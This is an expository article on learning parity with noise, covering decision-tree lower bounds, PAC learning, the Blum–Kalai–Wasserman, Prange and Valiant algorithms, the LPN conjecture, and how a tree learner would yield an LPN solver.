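# Learning parity with noise and the cost of learning decision trees

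## Decision trees, parities and the cost of learning them

In the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem, a hidden rule selects some of the d bits in an input and adds them modulo 2, so the label is 1 when an odd number of the selected bits are 1. The learner sees random inputs with their labels, a fraction of which are wrong, and must find which bits the rule adds. Most researchers believe that this takes far more than polynomial time, and cryptographers rely on that belief. The problem also matters for machine learning because a sum modulo 2 of a few bits is a small decision tree, and decision trees are among the most widely used models for classifying data. If noisy parity is hard, then learning small trees from noisy data is hard as well.

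### Trees and parities

A Boolean decision tree computes a 0 or a 1 from a string of d bits by reading one bit at a time. Each internal node reads one input bit and has a branch for each of its two values. Each leaf is labeled 0 or 1, and the tree's output is the label of the leaf reached from the root by following the branches that match the input. The depth h of the tree is the number of bits read on its longest path, and its size L is the number of leaves, which is at most 2^h.

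A parity function is the sum modulo 2 of a fixed subset of the input bits. A decision tree for the parity of three bits, x1, x2 and x3, reads x1 at the root, x2 at both children of the root, and x3 at all four nodes below them. With the 0-branch always on the left, the answers at its eight leaves are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 from left to right.

No smaller tree computes this function, and the same argument applies to the parity of any h bits. Suppose some path ends in a leaf without reading one of the h bits. Flipping that bit in an input that reaches the leaf changes the parity but not the tree's answer, so the tree is wrong on one of the two inputs. Every path must therefore read all h bits, which means a uniformly random input reaches any given leaf with probability at most 2^−h. Since these probabilities sum to 1 over all the leaves, the tree has at least 2^h leaves.

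The same pairing of inputs shows that a shallower tree cannot even approximate a parity. If the path to a leaf skips a relevant bit, the leaf is wrong on exactly half of the inputs that reach it, so on uniform inputs a tree of depth h − 1 predicts a parity of h bits no better than a coin toss does. Popular heuristics for growing trees, such as CART (1984) and ID3 (1986), also fail on parities because they start from the bit that best separates the 0s from the 1s. For a parity of two or more bits, splitting on a relevant bit leaves both halves of the data evenly mixed, just as splitting on an irrelevant bit does. Koch (2025) points out in *The Complexity of Learning Decision Trees* that neither heuristic comes with a formal guarantee.

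Parities are a small part of the class of decision trees. A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k bits. Every parity of k bits is a k-junta, and every k-junta has a tree of depth k that reads the relevant bits in turn. A learner that handles all trees of depth k must therefore handle these parities too.

### What counts as learning

The standard definition of successful learning comes from Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper "A Theory of the Learnable". *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys four decades of work on it. The target f is an unknown function from a known class. The learner receives m inputs, drawn independently from a probability distribution, with their labels, and outputs a hypothesis. It succeeds if the hypothesis disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of fresh inputs from the same distribution, and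 it must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. This is called probably (δ) approximately (ε) correct, or PAC, learning.

Results about learning trees depend heavily on several details that the definition leaves open, including the distribution of inputs. A distribution-free learner must succeed on every input distribution, which is a stronger requirement than succeeding on uniformly random bits. A lower bound for uniform inputs is therefore stronger than a distribution-free one, because a proof that no fast learner exists for uniform inputs also rules out a fast distribution-free learner.

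A proper learner of decision trees must output a tree, while an improper learner may output any predictor that runs fast enough. Koch studies only proper learners, reasoning that people who fit decision trees want a tree. A neural network trained on data from a tree is an improper learner, so a lower bound for proper learners does not apply to it.

In LPN, each label flips independently with probability η < 1/2. Without this noise, each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in d unknowns, one per input bit, and Gaussian elimination finds a consistent parity in polynomial time. On uniform inputs, a few more than d examples determine the parity with high probability. With noise, elimination fails because it adds equations together, and when each equation is wrong with probability η, the right-hand side of a sum of many equations is correct with probability close to 1/2. No polynomial-time algorithm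 for the noisy problem is known, and the LPN conjecture is that none exists.

All of this assumes that the learner cannot choose its inputs. A learner that can choose them can find a noise-free parity with d queries, by asking for the label of each input that contains a single 1. Queries also help with decision trees in general. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023), by Koch, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, cites an algorithm for uniform inputs that runs in almost polynomial time, poly(d) · L^O(log log L), but it needs queries and cannot run on random examples alone.

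A learner uses three resources: the number m of examples, the running time T and the memory. Running time bounds the other two, because a program that halts after T steps has read at most T examples and filled at most T cells of memory. Neither of the other two bounds running time so simply. For instance, a learner may read very few examples and then compute for a very long time.

### How many examples carry enough information

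Suppose first that computing time is free. A sample of m noise-free examples can have at most 2^m different strings of labels, so telling N functions apart takes at least log2 N examples. Roughly that many are also enough. A hypothesis with error above ε agrees with all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The class contains at most N such bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most N · e^(−εm). This falls to δ once

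m = (1/ε) · (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

Any function in the class that fits a sample of this size is then good enough. Servedio concludes that even the class of all polynomial-size circuits is learnable from polynomially many examples, although the learner still has to find a function that fits them.

A full decision tree of depth h has 2^h − 1 internal nodes, each reading one of d bits, and 2^h leaves, each giving one of two answers. The base-2 logarithm of the number of such trees is therefore at most about 2^h · (log2 d + 1), which is of the order of 2^h log d. For d = 1000 and h = 10, this is about 11,200 bits.

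The exhaustive method that Koch, Strassle and Tan describe in *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) uses on the order of L log d examples, but it then takes time 2^O(d) to find a smallest tree that fits them by dynamic programming. They know of no faster method if the output must be as small as the target tree.

### Ten bits out of a thousand

There are about 2.6 × 10^23 parities of k = 10 bits among d = 1000 uniformly random input bits, so specifying one takes 78 bits of information. (Specifying a general decision tree of depth 10 takes over a hundred times as many bits.) Without noise, a few more than 78 examples would be enough to identify the parity.

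Now let one label in ten be wrong, η = 0.1. The uncertainty that this noise adds to a label is its binary entropy,

0.1 · log2(1/0.1) + 0.9 · log2(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits,

so each label still carries about 0.53 bits about the parity. Dividing 78 by 0.53 gives roughly 150 examples. The learner that reaches this figure goes through all the candidates and keeps the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. The true parity disagrees with about 15 labels out of 150, and a wrong one with about 75. With 2.6 × 10^23 wrong ones in play, a few will come much closer than 75 by luck, which is why 150 examples are only just enough. The search succeeds more often than not at 150, and about 99 times in 100 at 200.

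It is too slow to be practical, since a processor that tests a billion candidates a second would need more than eight million years. Adding hardware soon stops being a realistic option as k grows. At k = 20 there are 3.4 × 10^41 candidates, so the search takes about 10^18 times longer, although the information needed rises only to 138 bits, or about 260 noisy examples.

### The best known algorithm for trees

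*Learning decision trees from random examples*, published by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler in 1989, gave a much better algorithm than exhaustive search. It learns trees with L leaves in time d^O(log L) under any distribution, using a measure they called rank. A leaf has rank 0. If a tree's two subtrees differ in rank, the tree takes the larger rank, and if they have equal rank, it takes that rank plus one. A tree in which every internal node has a leaf as a child has rank 1 at any depth, while the full tree of depth h has rank h. Since rank rises only where two subtrees of equal rank meet, a tree of rank r has at least 2^r leaves, so r is at most log2 L.

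To fit a tree of rank r to a sample, the algorithm picks a bit, splits the sample on it, and tries to fit each half with rank r − 1. If both attempts succeed, it joins the two trees and stops. If both fail, it tries another bit. If exactly one succeeds, it retries the other half with rank r and, whatever the outcome, does not go back to try a different bit. This is safe because a tree that fits the whole sample also fits every part of it, so if either half has no tree of rank r, the whole sample has none either. It also saves time, because the search branches over many bits only when the permitted rank drops, which can happen at most r times on any path. The total time is of the order of m · (d + 1)^(2r).

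Other algorithms have since matched this bound, but none is known to beat it for arbitrary distributions. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) still gives d^O(log L) as the best known bound as of November 2026, even for improper learners. For trees whose size is polynomial in d, this is d^O(log d), only a little worse than polynomial. In the example above, though, the tree of a 10-bit parity is full, so its rank is 10 and the guarantee is 1001^20, or about 10^60. Even without noise, this is far worse than testing the parities one by one.

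The algorithm also needs many examples. Its output can have as many as d^O(log L) leaves, and a fit from so rich a class is little evidence of accuracy unless the sample is very large. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this richness as the size of the largest set of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that distribution-free learning of any class takes at least on the order of its VC dimension divided by ε examples. *On the Number of Examples and Stages Needed for Learning Decision Trees* gives the VC dimension of trees of rank at most r as the number of ways to choose at most r of the d bits. With d = 1000 and r = 10, that is 2.7 × 10^23, whereas 11,200 bits are enough to describe a tree of depth 10.

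Ehrenfeucht and Haussler asked whether a number of examples polynomial in d and L would be enough. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* gives an algorithm that uses about 2^(L^(1/3)) · log d examples, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and runs in time about d^(L^(1/3)). For small trees, this takes fewer examples but more time.

Much of the later work, as *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) recounts, restricts the inputs to the uniform distribution. Learning then no longer requires a large number of examples. In a tree with L leaves, a random input reaches any given leaf below depth log2(L/ε) with probability less than ε/L, so cutting the tree off at that depth reduces accuracy by at most ε. Dinesh Mehta and Vijay Raghavan used this in 2002 to search only among shallow trees with few leaves. Their dynamic program uses a lot of memory because it stores a result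 for every way of fixing a few bits. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) avoided this memory use with a variant of the 1989 algorithm.

| Learner | Inputs | Examples | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive fit | any distribution | O(L log d) | 2^O(d) | at most 2^O(d) |
| Ehrenfeucht and Haussler | any distribution | d^O(log L) | d^O(log L) | d^O(log L) |
| Mehta and Raghavan | uniform | poly(L, 1/ε) · log d | d^O(log(L/ε)) | d^O(log(L/ε)) |
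| *Top-down induction of decision trees* | uniform | poly(L, 1/ε) · log d | poly(L, 1/ε) · d^O(log L) | poly(d, L, 1/ε) |

In the last row, the number of examples and the memory both drop to polynomial, but the running time still has log L in its exponent. These bounds assume labels without noise. In the noisy example, 150 labeled examples contain enough information to identify the ten bits out of a thousand, but the obvious method tests about 10^23 candidates. A learner with a limited running time may need many more examples.

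## Learning parity with noise: the best algorithms and the grounds for thinking it hard

The simplest way to find a noisy parity is to test every candidate. Faster algorithms exist, and every lower bound based on LPN assumes that no algorithm is much faster than these.

### The problem stated exactly

A secret string s of d bits records the parity, with a 1 in each position that the parity includes. An example consists of a uniformly random string x of d bits and a label

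y = s1·x1 + s2·x2 + … + sd·xd + e (mod 2),

where the error e is 1 with probability η and 0 otherwise, independently for each example. Given m examples, the learner must output s. The secret is usually uniformly random too, so about half of its bits are ones.

In coding theory, LPN is known as decoding a random linear code. The secret is the message, the correct labels are its encoding, and the receiver has to recover the message despite random transmission errors. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) compares LPN with learning with errors (LWE), a problem from lattice-based cryptography. LWE has the same form but uses arithmetic modulo a larger number q, and its errors cluster around 0.

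In sparse LPN, the version that matters for small trees, the learner knows that only k of the secret's d bits are ones. Some cryptographers use the same name for a problem in which the inputs x have only k ones and the secret is arbitrary. That problem has polynomial-time algorithms once m exceeds roughly d^(k/2), and *Algorithms for Sparse LWE and LPN with Small Secrets* (Agrawal, Bagchi and Kumar, 2026) gives new trade-offs for it between examples and time. These results do not carry over to sparse secrets.

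### Why elimination fails

Take d = 3 and s = 101, and suppose that the learner draws the inputs 110, 011 and 111. Their correct labels are 1, 1 and 0, which gives three equations:

s1 + s2 = 1
s2 + s3 = 1
s1 + s2 + s3 = 0

Adding the first equation to the third leaves s3 = 1. The second then gives s2 = 0, and the first gives s1 = 1. If the first label is wrong and reads 0, the same steps give s3 = 0, s2 = 1 and s1 = 1. One wrong label has changed two of the three bits, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake.

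With more bits the damage is worse, because elimination on d random equations expresses each secret bit as a sum of about d/2 labels. To see what this does to the noise, write +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. The average for a single label is then 1 − 2η. Adding labels modulo 2 multiplies these numbers, and the average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages. A sum of r labels therefore has average (1 − 2η)^r, which is its bias. As Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, put it, the sum is correct with probability

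1/2 + (1/2)·(1 − 2η)^r.

For d = 100 and η = 0.1, elimination adds about 50 labels for each secret bit, and 0.8^50 is about 1.4 × 10^−5, so each answer is right with probability 0.500007. A majority vote over many fresh answers will find the bit, but the number of answers needed grows as one over the square of the bias, and finding one bit with 99% probability takes about 27 billion of them.

Eugene Prange proposed a better way to use elimination in 1962, for decoding. The learner picks 100 linearly independent examples, solves for s as if all their labels were correct, and tests the answer on other examples, where the true secret disagrees with a tenth of the labels and any other candidate with about half. The chance that 100 labels are all correct is 0.9^100, so the method takes about 38,000 attempts, which a laptop can make in seconds. In general it takes about (1/(1 − η))^d attempts.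 At η = 0.1 this is 2^(0.15d), which is about 10^46 for d = 1000. Later refinements of Prange's method have reduced the constant in the exponent, but the exponent is still proportional to d.

### The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a way to isolate a secret bit by adding far fewer labels than elimination does. Elimination uses only about d examples, so it has to add many labels together. A learner with a huge number of examples can look for pairs of inputs that agree on many bits, and adding such a pair cancels all of those bits at once.

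The algorithm splits each *d*-bit input into *a* blocks of *b* bits, so *d* = *ab*. For example, a 100-bit input can be split into four blocks of 25 bits, each with 2^25 (about 34 million) possible values.

The learner draws a·2^b examples, here 134 million, and sorts them into bins by the value of their last block. In each bin it picks one example at random, adds it to each of the others, labels included, and then discards it. Two inputs from the same bin agree on their last block, so their sum has only zeros there. This removes at most one example per bin, which leaves at least 101 million sums of two examples each.

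It then does the same with the third block and then the second. At least 67 million sums are left after the third, and at least 34 million after the second. Each remaining sum combines eight original examples, and its input is zero outside the first block.

The surviving inputs are uniformly random within the first block, and there are about as many of them as there are 25-bit strings, so the string 1000…0 appears with probability about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. When it appears, its label is a noisy copy of s1 with a bias of 0.8^8, or about 0.17, so it is right 58% of the time. Otherwise, the learner starts again with new examples. Fewer than 200 such labels, each from a fresh run, are enough to get s1 right 99 times in 100, compared with 27 billion for plain elimination. To find s2, the learner rotates every input by one place and repeats the procedure.

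Getting all 100 bits right with 99% confidence takes about 480 votes for each bit. The learner can reuse the same examples for every bit, so it draws about 10^11 in total. A practical program would waste fewer examples. The 34 million survivors are noisy equations in the same 25 unknown bits, so the program can find a quarter of the secret from a single run by testing all 2^25 settings of those bits on a few thousand survivors.

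Using more blocks shortens each block and reduces the stock of examples needed, but each extra block doubles the number of labels in the final sum. Blum and colleagues balance these effects by using a = (1/2)·log2 d blocks of b = 2d/log2 d bits. The final sum then has about √d/2 labels, so the voting takes (1/(1 − 2η))^O(√d) time, which is much less than 2^b. The total running time and the number of examples are both 2^O(d/log d).

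At d = 100 and η = 0.1, the algorithm is much slower than Prange's method, and by these counts it becomes faster only when d is in the thousands. Heavy noise slows it far less. At η = 0.4, Prange's method takes about 10^22 attempts even for d = 100, whereas the algorithm needs roughly 10^17 examples with three blocks of 33 or 34 bits.

The algorithm improves only slightly on 2^d, as its inventors admit, but it runs in polynomial time when the parity involves only the first O(log d · log log d) bits of the input. These parities were the first functions known to be efficiently learnable from noisy labels even though algorithms that use only averages over the data provably cannot learn them efficiently.

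Blum and colleagues also suggest that a faster algorithm might come from finding shorter sums of examples. With polynomially many examples of a parity on the first log d · log log d bits, any given input is the sum of some O(log log d) of them, but their algorithm needs a sum of O(log d). A fast way to find a sum within a constant factor of the shortest would solve LPN in time 2^O(√d).

### Fewer examples, more time

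A weakness of the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm is that it needs almost as many examples as steps of running time. In 2005, Vadim Lyubashevsky showed that d^(1+ε) examples are enough, for any constant ε > 0, but his method increases the running time to 2^O(d/log log d).

The learner manufactures examples by starting with d^(1+ε) real ones and adding up random groups of about d/log d of them. There are so many possible groups that the sums look like fresh, uniformly random inputs. Their labels are so noisy, with a bias of only 2^−O(d/log d), that the method works only if the algorithm run on them can tolerate such noise.

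It can, given larger blocks. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, write the running time of the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, up to a factor for the desired confidence, as at most

(1/2 − η)^(−C·2^a) · 2^(C·d/a)

for the best choice of a, where C is a constant. With labels this noisy, the first factor would explode if a were of the order of log d. Taking a = (1/2)·log2 log2 d keeps it at 2^O(d/√log d), and the second factor becomes 2^O(d/log log d), which dominates.

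The formula also shows that the original algorithm still runs in time 2^O(d/log d) when η is within 2^(−√d) of 1/2. The bound rises to 2^O(d/log log log d) only when the gap shrinks to 2^(−d/log log d). Blum and colleagues had already posed the problem of doing better in that range, which remains open. Golowich and colleagues base a result about reinforcement learning on the assumption that no algorithm can do much better.

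| Method, for constant η | Examples | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | O(d) | about 2^d | poly(d) |
| Prange's method | O(d) | about (1/(1 − η))^d | poly(d) |
| Blum–Kalai–Wasserman | 2^O(d/log d) | 2^O(d/log d) | 2^O(d/log d) |
| Lyubashevsky | d^(1+ε) | 2^O(d/log log d) | 2^O(d/log log d) |

### Sparse parities

When k is small, exhaustive search is a more natural method than any of these, because there are far fewer than 2^d candidates. It tries every set of k bits, of which there are at most d^k, and needs only on the order of k·log d examples. This takes polynomial time for any fixed k, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for k that grows with d, however slowly.

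Without noise, a learner could use the fact that a parity of k bits is the sum of two parities of k/2 bits. It would list all the half-size parities, about d^(k/2) of them, and sort the list to quickly find two that add up to the labels on every example. With noise, the right pair agrees with the labels on only about a fraction 1 − η of the examples, so sorting no longer matches the two halves. Comparing all pairs takes about d^k steps, as many as trying every parity of k bits.

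Gregory Valiant found a faster way to pick out the right pair. His algorithm treats each half-size parity as a column of +1s and −1s, one for each example. It adds the columns in groups, with random signs, and multiplies the resulting smaller matrices with a fast matrix-multiplication algorithm. An unusually large entry in the product shows which two groups contain the matching pair. The running time is roughly d^(0.8k). The columns need a lot of memory because there are 8 × 10^12 of them when d = 1000 and k = 10.

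Prange's method also works for sparse parities. To find ten relevant bits out of a thousand with η = 0.1, the learner can pick 100 of the 1000 bits at random, ignore the rest, and run elimination on 100 examples. This succeeds if the chosen bits include all ten relevant ones, which has probability 6.6 × 10^−11, and all 100 labels are correct, which has probability 2.7 × 10^−5. The learner therefore needs about 6 × 10^14 attempts, compared with 2.6 × 10^23 candidates for exhaustive search. A thousand processors, each making a million attempts a second, would take about a week, so a well-funded learner could solve the problem from the last section at this size and noise rate.

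For general d, k and η, the number of attempts is about (e·η·d/k)^k, where e is the base of natural logarithms. If the noise is constant, d is still raised to the power k, so Valiant's method is faster for large d. If the noise falls as d grows, the gamble can be faster. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-Noise*, presented in 2025, gives a framework for the low-noise case that uses only polynomial memory and does not need fast matrix multiplication.

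Bshouty and Haddad (2024) report in *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* that, when k is known, every algorithm in the literature takes time d^(ck) for some constant c < 1. Researchers have reduced c, but the exponent is still proportional to k.

### The conjecture

The conjecture comes in several strengths, and lower bounds for trees need one of the stronger ones. Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2021), in *One Network Fits All?*, a study of whether one neural network can learn many unrelated tasks, state it for a noise rate of 0.1 and in two parts:

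- Any algorithm that finds a secret of d bits needs at least 2^Ω̃(d) "time or examples".
- If the secret has only k ones, with k ≪ d, any algorithm that finds it needs at least d^Ω(k) "time or examples".

The tilde in Ω̃(d) hides factors that are powers of log d. Without it, the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm would refute the first part of the conjecture, since d/log d grows more slowly than any constant fraction of d. The conjecture still allows faster algorithms, say one that takes time 2^(d/(log d)^5), but rules out one that takes time 2^O(√d).

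The conjectured lower bound on "time or examples" is a lower bound on running time, because reading that many examples takes at least that much time. No such bound could hold for examples alone, because exhaustive search succeeds with O(d) of them.

The condition k ≪ d has to be stricter than k = o(d). For k = d/log2 d, the sparse bound would be 2^Ω(d), but there are only about 2^(d·log log d/log d) candidates, so exhaustive search is faster than the bound allows. The version in *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) has the same problem, because it excludes time d^o(k) whenever k = o(d). Both versions make sense if k is at most d^(1−ε) for some constant ε > 0, a range that easily includes small trees.

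Other papers assume less. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes only that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm recovers a uniformly random secret with constant probability. This is much easier to believe than a specific exponent, but it does not rule out an algorithm that takes time d^(log log d), whereas the sparse part of the stronger conjecture rules out one that takes time d^√k.

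If LPN is hard at noise rate 0.1, it is also hard at every higher rate below 1/2, because a learner can add noise to the labels and then run a solver for the noisier problem. To raise the rate from η to η′, the learner flips each label with probability (η′ − η)/(1 − 2η), which is 0.1875 when going from 0.1 to 0.25. The argument does not work in the other direction, so evidence that LPN is hard at a very high noise rate is little evidence that it is hard at 0.1.

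### Grounds for believing it

People believe the conjecture mainly because many have looked for a better algorithm and failed. Coding theorists have worked on decoding random linear codes since the 1960s, and learning theorists began studying noisy parity in the early 1990s. The exponent of the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, from 2000, is still the best known. Bshouty and Haddad call it the record, and Servedio gave the same figure in November 2025. In September 2026, *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) listed polynomial-time learning of noisy parities among its open questions. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026), from the same month, still cites Blum, Kalai and Wasserman for a subexponential algorithm. It notes that their method extends to adversarial label errors on uniform inputs, because a known reduction turns these into random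 errors.

So the best published exponents at the end of 2026 are d/log d for dense secrets and roughly 0.8k, as a power of d, for sparse ones. No published result by people or by AI has changed their form. Unpublished AI results are harder to judge. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies say that the US government's post-quantum standards are unaffected, but they will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well those models would do on LPN.

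A second kind of evidence is that LPN does not get easier in several ways one might hope. For example, the hard secrets are not rare. No secret is harder than a typical one, because a learner can disguise any secret s as a random one. The learner picks a random string r and adds r1·x1 + … + rd·xd to each label, which produces examples for the secret s + r with the same noise. Since s + r is uniformly random whatever s was, an algorithm that works for one secret in a hundred will work for any secret after a few hundred tries with different r. (For sparse secrets, adding r would destroy the sparsity, but shuffling the d positions at random has the same effect.) Aggarwal, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*, go further and show how to turn a solver that rarely succeeds into a stronger one.

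Deciding whether the labels follow some noisy parity or are just coin tosses is no easier than finding the parity. Bshouty and Haddad describe the argument, which goes back to work of the early 1990s. Suppose that a program can tell noisy k-bit parities from coin tosses. To find out whether the parity includes bit i, we replace that bit in every example with a fresh random bit. If the parity does not include bit i, the examples still follow the same noisy parity, and the program reports a parity. If it does, the labels now depend on a bit that the program is not given, so they look like coin tosses. Repeating this for all d bits reveals the secret parity.

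Their own theorem concerns an even more modest task, estimating how many bits are relevant. The estimate can be very crude. For a parity of k bits, any answer between γ⁻¹(k) and γ(k) is acceptable, where γ can be any fixed increasing function, such as k² or 2^k. Even so, a polynomial-time program for this task would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for k-sparse parities, for some k that grows with d. These equivalences imply that an efficient algorithm for one version would give efficient algorithms for all of them, so the failed attempts on each version count as evidence that the others are hard. The equivalences do not themselves prove that LPN is hard.

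Cryptography gives people a reason to keep looking for faster LPN algorithms. Constructions from symmetric-key primitives to public-key encryption rely on the hardness of LPN, according to *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Michael Alekhnovich's 2003 public-key scheme needs a noise rate of about 1/√d, well below 0.1 for large d. Lower noise makes the problem easier, so relying on such a scheme requires a stronger assumption than the hardness of LPN at constant noise. But most of these schemes would be safe even if LPN took only slightly more than polynomial time at their noise rate, so the fact that they remain unbroken supports the weaker forms of the conjecture better than it supports an exponent of Ω(k).

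The most convincing support would be a worst-case reduction, a proof that solving random instances of LPN would also solve the hardest instances of some other problem. LWE has such proofs, based on lattice problems. Zvika Brakerski and colleagues gave the first for LPN in 2019. They reduce the nearest codeword problem, in which the matrix is arbitrary instead of random, to LPN. However, their reduction starts from a fairly easy version of the worst-case problem, with an error rate of only about (log d)²/d, which a quasi-polynomial algorithm already solves, and produces a very hard version of LPN, with noise of 1/2 − 1/poly(d).

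Yu Yu and Jiang Zhang showed in 2021 that, for a constant c between 0 and 1, if the nearest codeword problem with error rate d^(−c) takes time exponential in d^(1−c) in the worst case, then LPN with constant noise takes time 2^Ω(d^(1−c)). Constant noise is the right rate, but the bound falls well short of 2^Ω̃(d), and the premise is an unproven conjecture about decoding. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, who work towards a similar result for low noise, still describe a worst-case foundation for LPN as a central open question.

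### Where the evidence is thin

Nobody has proved that LPN takes more than polynomial time, and a proof is unlikely soon because it would also prove that P does not equal NP. A learner can quickly check a proposed secret by counting the examples that disagree with it, so LPN could be solved in polynomial time if P equaled NP.

No one has shown that LPN is NP-hard either, which would tie it to thousands of other problems. The nearest codeword problem is NP-hard, but only because its instances can have specially built matrices. Bshouty and Haddad cite a similar result for parities with noiseless labels and an arbitrary input distribution. Unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of relevant bits within a certain constant factor. On uniform inputs, Gaussian elimination solves the same noiseless problem quickly. These proofs do not apply to LPN, because its inputs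 are uniform and its difficulty comes only from the noise.

The main evidence for the conjecture is therefore that no one has found a good algorithm, and that kind of evidence looks weaker after 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the satisfiability problem 3-SAT with a similar record of failed attacks, was refuted in October, and a new algorithm for lattice problems appeared the same year.

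Some versions of LPN are easy, depending on the noise. The problem gets gradually easier as the noise rate η falls. Each attempt of Prange's method succeeds with probability (1 − η)^d, which is close to e^(−ηd) for small η. The method therefore runs in polynomial time when η = (log d)/d and takes about e^√d attempts when η = 1/√d. The conjecture for η = 0.1 does not cover data sets whose noise rate shrinks as the inputs get longer.

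Even a high noise rate is no protection if the errors have structure. Suppose that examples come in pairs and that at most one label in each pair is wrong. A quarter of all labels could then be wrong, or more. But for every pair (x, y) and (x′, y′), at least one of the two equations holds, so

(y + s·x)·(y′ + s·x′) = 0 (mod 2),

where s·x stands for s1·x1 + … + sd·xd. This equation is always true. It contains products such as s1·s2, so it is not linear, but a learner can treat each product as a new unknown. For d = 100 there are 4,950 products and 100 single bits, and a somewhat larger number of pairs is enough for ordinary elimination to find them all. Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge introduced this method in 2011. *Toward Quantum Advantage in Learning Parities with Structured Noise* (2026) observes that it takes very little structure to get started. If the errors in a group of examples can never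 form one particular pattern, some polynomial equation of this kind holds for every group. It also points out that at low noise rates, random errors will usually fit such a structure by chance.

Slight dependence between errors, however, does not make the problem easy. Golowich and colleagues prove that if examples arrive in small batches, and each error is nearly a coin toss regardless of the other errors in its batch, the problem is at least as hard as ordinary LPN with somewhat less noise. Unlike in the easy cases above, every pattern of errors is still possible in these batches.

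Researchers widely conjecture that LPN is hard for quantum algorithms as well, as Gollakota and Liang (2022) note in *On the Hardness of PAC-learning Stabilizer States with Noise*. This changes if the data are also quantum. A quantum example is a physical state that combines all 2^d inputs with their labels in superposition, and a standard circuit can extract the secret from a modest number of such states even when the labels are noisy. This does not contradict the conjecture, which is about ordinary examples drawn one at a time, like those in a table of training data for a decision tree.

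## How a learner for decision trees would solve noisy parity

A parity of h bits can be written as a decision tree of depth h, so an algorithm that learns every such tree from noisy labels also learns noisy parities of h bits. But the algorithm returns a hypothesis that predicts labels, perhaps a neural network with millions of weights, whereas solving LPN means finding the secret itself. To turn a tree learner into an LPN solver, we need an efficient way to recover the secret from any accurate hypothesis.

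### Running the tree learner

Suppose an algorithm learns trees of depth h on uniform inputs when each label is wrong with probability η. To solve sparse LPN with k = h, we pass the LPN examples to this algorithm unchanged. They meet its conditions because the inputs are uniform, a tree of depth h computes the correct labels, and the errors are independent with rate η. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a hypothesis f that differs from the hidden parity on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

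*Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* states the sparse LPN conjecture for algorithms with limited running time but unlimited examples, so the tree learner can use any number of them.

The error ε is measured against the correct labels, which the solver never sees. The error rate of f against the noisy labels is η + (1 − 2η)ε. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, f disagrees with 18% of the noisy labels, and in half of those cases f is right and the label is wrong.

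### Reading the secret off the hypothesis

The solver cannot query the hidden parity, but it can evaluate f on any input. It uses random inputs to recover the secret rather than reading it off the d inputs that contain a single 1, because f could be wrong on all d of those and still have a tiny overall error.

To find bit i of the secret, the solver draws a random string r and flips its bit i to get r′. The hidden parity changes between r and r′ exactly when it includes bit i, so the solver takes f(r) + f(r′) (mod 2) as a vote on s_i. The vote is correct whenever f is right on both strings. Each string on its own is uniformly random, so f is wrong on each with probability at most ε, and on at least one of them with probability at most 2ε. If ε is below 1/4, each vote is correct with probability greater than 1/2, and the majority of enough votes gives s_i with high probability.

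With ε = 0.1, each vote is wrong with probability at most 0.2. A majority of 41 votes is wrong with probability below 1 in 100,000, so for d = 1000 the solver gets all 1,000 bits right with probability above 99%. This takes 82,000 evaluations of f and no further examples. In general, the solver needs on the order of log d votes for each bit.

The bound of 2ε cannot be improved. Suppose that f is wrong exactly when x5 = x6 = x7 = 1, so ε = 1/8, and that the parity includes none of these three bits. For x1, f is either wrong on both r and r′ or right on both, so any errors cancel and every vote is correct. For x5, f is wrong on exactly one of the two strings whenever x6 = x7 = 1, so a quarter of the votes are wrong. If f is instead wrong whenever x5 = x6 = 1, then ε = 1/4 and half of the votes on x5 are wrong, so more votes would not help.

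### When the hypothesis is barely better than chance

Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a method in 1989 that works for any error noticeably below 1/2. The simple vote needs two evaluations of f to both be correct, and their method replaces one of them with a guess.

In Charles Rackoff's version, the solver draws t random strings and guesses the hidden parity's value on each, trying all 2^t combinations of guesses. The parity of a sum of strings is the sum of their parities, so correct guesses also give the solver the parity of all 2^t − 1 sums it can form from the strings. For each sum r, the solver flips bit i to get r′ and adds f(r′) to the parity of r. The result is a vote on whether the hidden parity includes bit i, and it is wrong only if f is wrong on r′, which has probability at most ε. The votes are only pairwise independent, but that is enough for Chebyshev's inequality to show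 that the majority of many votes is reliable.

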